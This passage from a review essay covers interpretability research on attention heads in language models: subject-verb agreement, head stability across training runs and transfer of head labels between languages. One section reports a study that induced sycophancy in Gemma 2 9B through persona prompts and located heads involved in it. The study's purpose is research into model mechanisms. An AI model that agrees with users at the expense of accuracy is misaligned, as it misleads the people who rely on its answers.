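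A score of 32.1% is worse than guessing because the models favour the singular, while 99% of the participles in the most difficult sentences, where none of the simple rules works, are plural. A model that loses the number information will therefore usually be wrong. This imbalance can't explain why masking "que" hurts participles so much more than main verbs, since 96% of the main verbs at that level are plural too, and their accuracy falls only from 94.1% to 89.3%. Participles also have fewer words in between for the model to use (five on average, against 11), but that isn't a sufficient explanation either, because masking all the *other* words in between lowers accuracy on hard participles by 9 points, while masking "que" alone lowers it by 45.

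The masking applied to every attention head at once, so the experiment doesn't identify which heads fetch the number from "que". Masking the same word in one head at a time could help find them.

### A large shift in attention with no effect

Another disagreement concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is not a linguistic function, but *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) is useful here because it compares attention measures, probes and ablation in one model, Gemma 2 9B. The study used 948 situations with social pressure to agree, and ran each one with instructions to act as a neutral person and as three kinds of sycophant: warm, flattering and afraid of conflict.

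Jain and colleagues examined 96 attention heads and found that head 12 of layer 26 changed its attention most when the model played a sycophant. Removing it barely changed the model's predictions. They conclude that the persona, which earlier layers have already represented, causes the shift in attention, and that the shift does not produce the behaviour. They noticed head 7 of layer 30 only because removing it affected the model's predictions. It did not stand out on any of their six measures, which included how spread out its attention was and the length of its output vector.

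To judge how specific head 7 is to sycophancy, Jain and colleagues divide the damage from zeroing the head by the damage from replacing its output with an average. They take a high ratio as a sign that the average cannot stand in for the head, which seems backwards. A high ratio means that the average does much less damage than zeroing, so the constant part of the output accounts for most of the head's effect. Better evidence that the head is specific to sycophancy is that zeroing it disturbed the warm persona 2.34 times as much as the other two personas.

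The probe results also conflicted with the intervention results. Linear probes identified the persona with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. This is not very surprising, because each persona has its own fixed instructions in the prompt. Without those instructions, in situations designed to provoke each kind of sycophancy, a probe on layer 18 still reached 96.7%. Yet removing the directions that distinguish the personas had almost no effect at layer 18. At the most sensitive layer, removing them had about 6% of the effect of zeroing the layer's whole output, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions.

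They also removed heads in pairs, as the table recommends for suspected backups, and called a pair redundant if the joint damage was less than the sum of the separate damages. Real backups show the opposite, with little damage from either head alone and much more from both. The way they measured damage adds a further problem. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and grows roughly with the square of a small change. If removing two heads changes the model's scores by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and the heads don't interact at all, the ratio of joint damage to summed damage is roughly

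$$\frac{\|\delta_1 + \delta_2\|^2}{\|\delta_1\|^2 + \|\delta_2\|^2}$$

with lengths measured in a suitable way. This is 2 if the changes are identical and 0 if they cancel. The ratios that Jain and colleagues report for pairs run from 0.16 to 1.74, so they are no evidence of either cooperation or compensation. The log-probability margin from the worked example suits this test better, because small separate changes in it simply add up.

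### Heads that resemble the human brain

Instead of using a treebank or a probe, researchers sometimes look for parts of a model whose activity resembles human brain recordings. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this method finds the heads that a model needs. People and models completed abstract sequences, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The people completed sequences of icons while the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements, and 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters completed sequences of words.

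In one study, researchers measured how closely the similarities and differences among each attention head's outputs for eight sequence types matched those among brain recordings. They also used patching to estimate how much each head contributed to the right answer. The rank correlation between the two scores across a model's heads averaged 0.017.

Removing heads in order of their patching scores reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads, while removing them in order of brain similarity reduced it by up to 12.8 points more. The larger effect for patching is expected, since patching scores measure effects on the same task. Comparison with random heads is a fairer test of the brain scores. In 15 of the 17 models, removing brain-like heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, so the brain-like heads contributed to the computation, although other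 heads did most of it.

Many of the brain-like heads had an easily recognisable attention pattern. Pinier and colleagues call one group novelty heads because they attend to the symbol that occurs only once, which is also where people tend to look. Removing the 800 most novelty-like of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads lowered it to less than 50%. The random heads may have come from more important layers, which a layer-matched control would test. The attention pattern alone would suggest that novelty heads matter, because the symbol they attend to is the right answer in five of the eight sequence types. The heads with the highest patching scores attended to the same symbol in those five types, so where a head attended did not show whether the model depended on it.

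Other heads attend to repeated symbols. Removing 130 of them lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. A classifier could still identify the sequence type from the outputs of later heads with 100% accuracy, so probing those later heads would not have revealed the damage.

### What 337 articles show together

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles published up to July 2025 on syntax in transformer language models and collects 3,074 results from them in a database. Researchers can use it to compare the methods across the field.

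Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported that they had recovered syntactic information, and the rate differed little across grammatical phenomena. The models' accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs varied much more, with a median above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for reflexive pronouns and other binding, quantifiers, words like "any" and several other phenomena. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe is not a reliable sign of how well a model represents or uses syntax. They cite Agarwal and colleagues, who found little relation between probing results and model behaviour in 32 models.

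Part of the mismatch probably arises because the review counts each study as either recovering the information or not, while accuracy on minimal pairs is a matter of degree. Probes might reach 95% on agreement and 70% on quantifiers, and both would count as successes. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias also pushes the success rate up, and it could hide differences between phenomena.

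Only 19% of the studies use interventions, so most published claims about syntax in these models have no intervention result to put in the third column of the table. Without that result, we can't tell whether a claim belongs in the first row or the second.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and languages. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. English is the only language in 69% of the articles. A researcher studying what an attention head does in a current decoder, or in Turkish, will usually have to start from a label given to a head in an English BERT.

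### Carrying a label to another model

The label "layer 8, head 10" doesn't identify a matching head in a different model. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads together with their matrices leaves the layer's output unchanged. Another model might still have a head at roughly the same depth that does the same thing.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested a favourable case by training the same GPT-style models again from different random starting weights, up to 50 times each. For a head $h$ in one training run $m$, they looked for the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run $n$ and averaged the similarities:

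$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_{h'} \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(A_h^m(p),\, A_{h'}^n(p)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is a set of test texts and $A_h^m(p)$ is the head's attention pattern on text $p$. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth.

A similarity of 0.70 indicates less agreement than it seems to. If two heads both put 0.7 of their attention on the first token and the other 0.3 on two different words, their cosine similarity for that row is $0.49 / 0.58 \approx 0.84$, even though they have only the first token in common. Many heads in the middle layers may therefore have no real counterpart in the next training run.

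Probing studies also find syntax most often in the middle layers, according to Graichen and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because most of those probes read whole layers, and Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream varies much less between runs than the heads do. Models may reliably end up with the same information at the same depth while dividing the work differently among their heads in each run. If so, a layer's label would carry over to another run better than a head's label. In the deeper layers, the less stable heads also tended to matter more than others in the same layer, so a researcher can't assume that heads without counterparts are unimportant.

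Simple functions are easier to find again in other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token as Pythia models trained. These heads appeared after about 1,000 steps across random seeds and models, but their locations in the network varied.

When moving to another model, it is safer to reuse the search procedure than the head labels, though the procedure may also need adjusting. For example, RoBERTa looked worse than BERT under the most-attended-word rule, but not under the spanning-tree method. Kumon and Yanaka rightly ran a new search for filler-gap heads in Gemma 3 before scaling them.

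### Carrying a label to another language

A multilingual model uses the same heads for every language, so researchers can check directly whether a head does the same thing in two languages. Often it does, at least in part. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, studied retrieval heads, which attend to a fact in a long text as the model repeats it (again not a grammatical function). Between 41.5% and 57.6% of these heads, depending on the model, did this in all five languages tested, and 12% to 26% did it in only one. *Focusing on Language* (2025) reports heads that help in every language tested, but by different amounts.

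Patel and colleagues also show how much a head's label depends on the scoring method. Their alternative score counts attention from a word in the answer to its *translation* in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the top 25 heads by the original score lowered accuracy on maths problems in four languages by 21.8 points on average. Masking the top 25 by the new score lowered it by 54.0 points, although the problems required no translation.

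Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues provide the best evidence for grammar in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026). They gave models from five families prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb *speak* in present tense: he", translated into 29 languages. They patched in each head's output from a prompt with a different pronoun and measured how far the prediction moved towards that pronoun's verb form. This produced a map of the heads' effects for each language, and they correlated the maps between languages within each model.

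The 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps. Their maps were much less similar to those of four languages whose verbs don't change, such as Swedish. The prompts had the same structure in every language, so a shared way of processing the prompt cannot explain that difference. English fell in between, and its map looked more like those of the 24 languages for contrasts involving the third person singular, where English verbs do change.

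Heads that ranked among the top 20 in two languages divided their attention similarly in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares only three shares of attention, those going to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. Even the average profiles of inflecting and non-inflecting languages, which Gidi and colleagues present as clearly different, would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The patching results are stronger evidence, but they come from an artificial prompt and only from cases where the model got the verb right, so they don't establish that the same heads handle agreement across a relative clause.

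*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) supports the idea of shared grammar with a different method. It used distributed alignment search to learn directions that control a construction in one language, and found that they also controlled it in others, significantly better than baseline directions did. These directions lie in the model's vectors, so the result shows that the languages share a representation, but not that they share particular heads.

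A head's agreement label is most likely to carry over between languages that mark agreement in similar ways. English is a poor starting point because most of its verbs take the same form after "I", "you", "we" and "they". A search that contrasts "I speak" with "you speak" doesn't require the model to change the verb form, so it could miss heads that distinguish "hablo" from "hablas" in Spanish.
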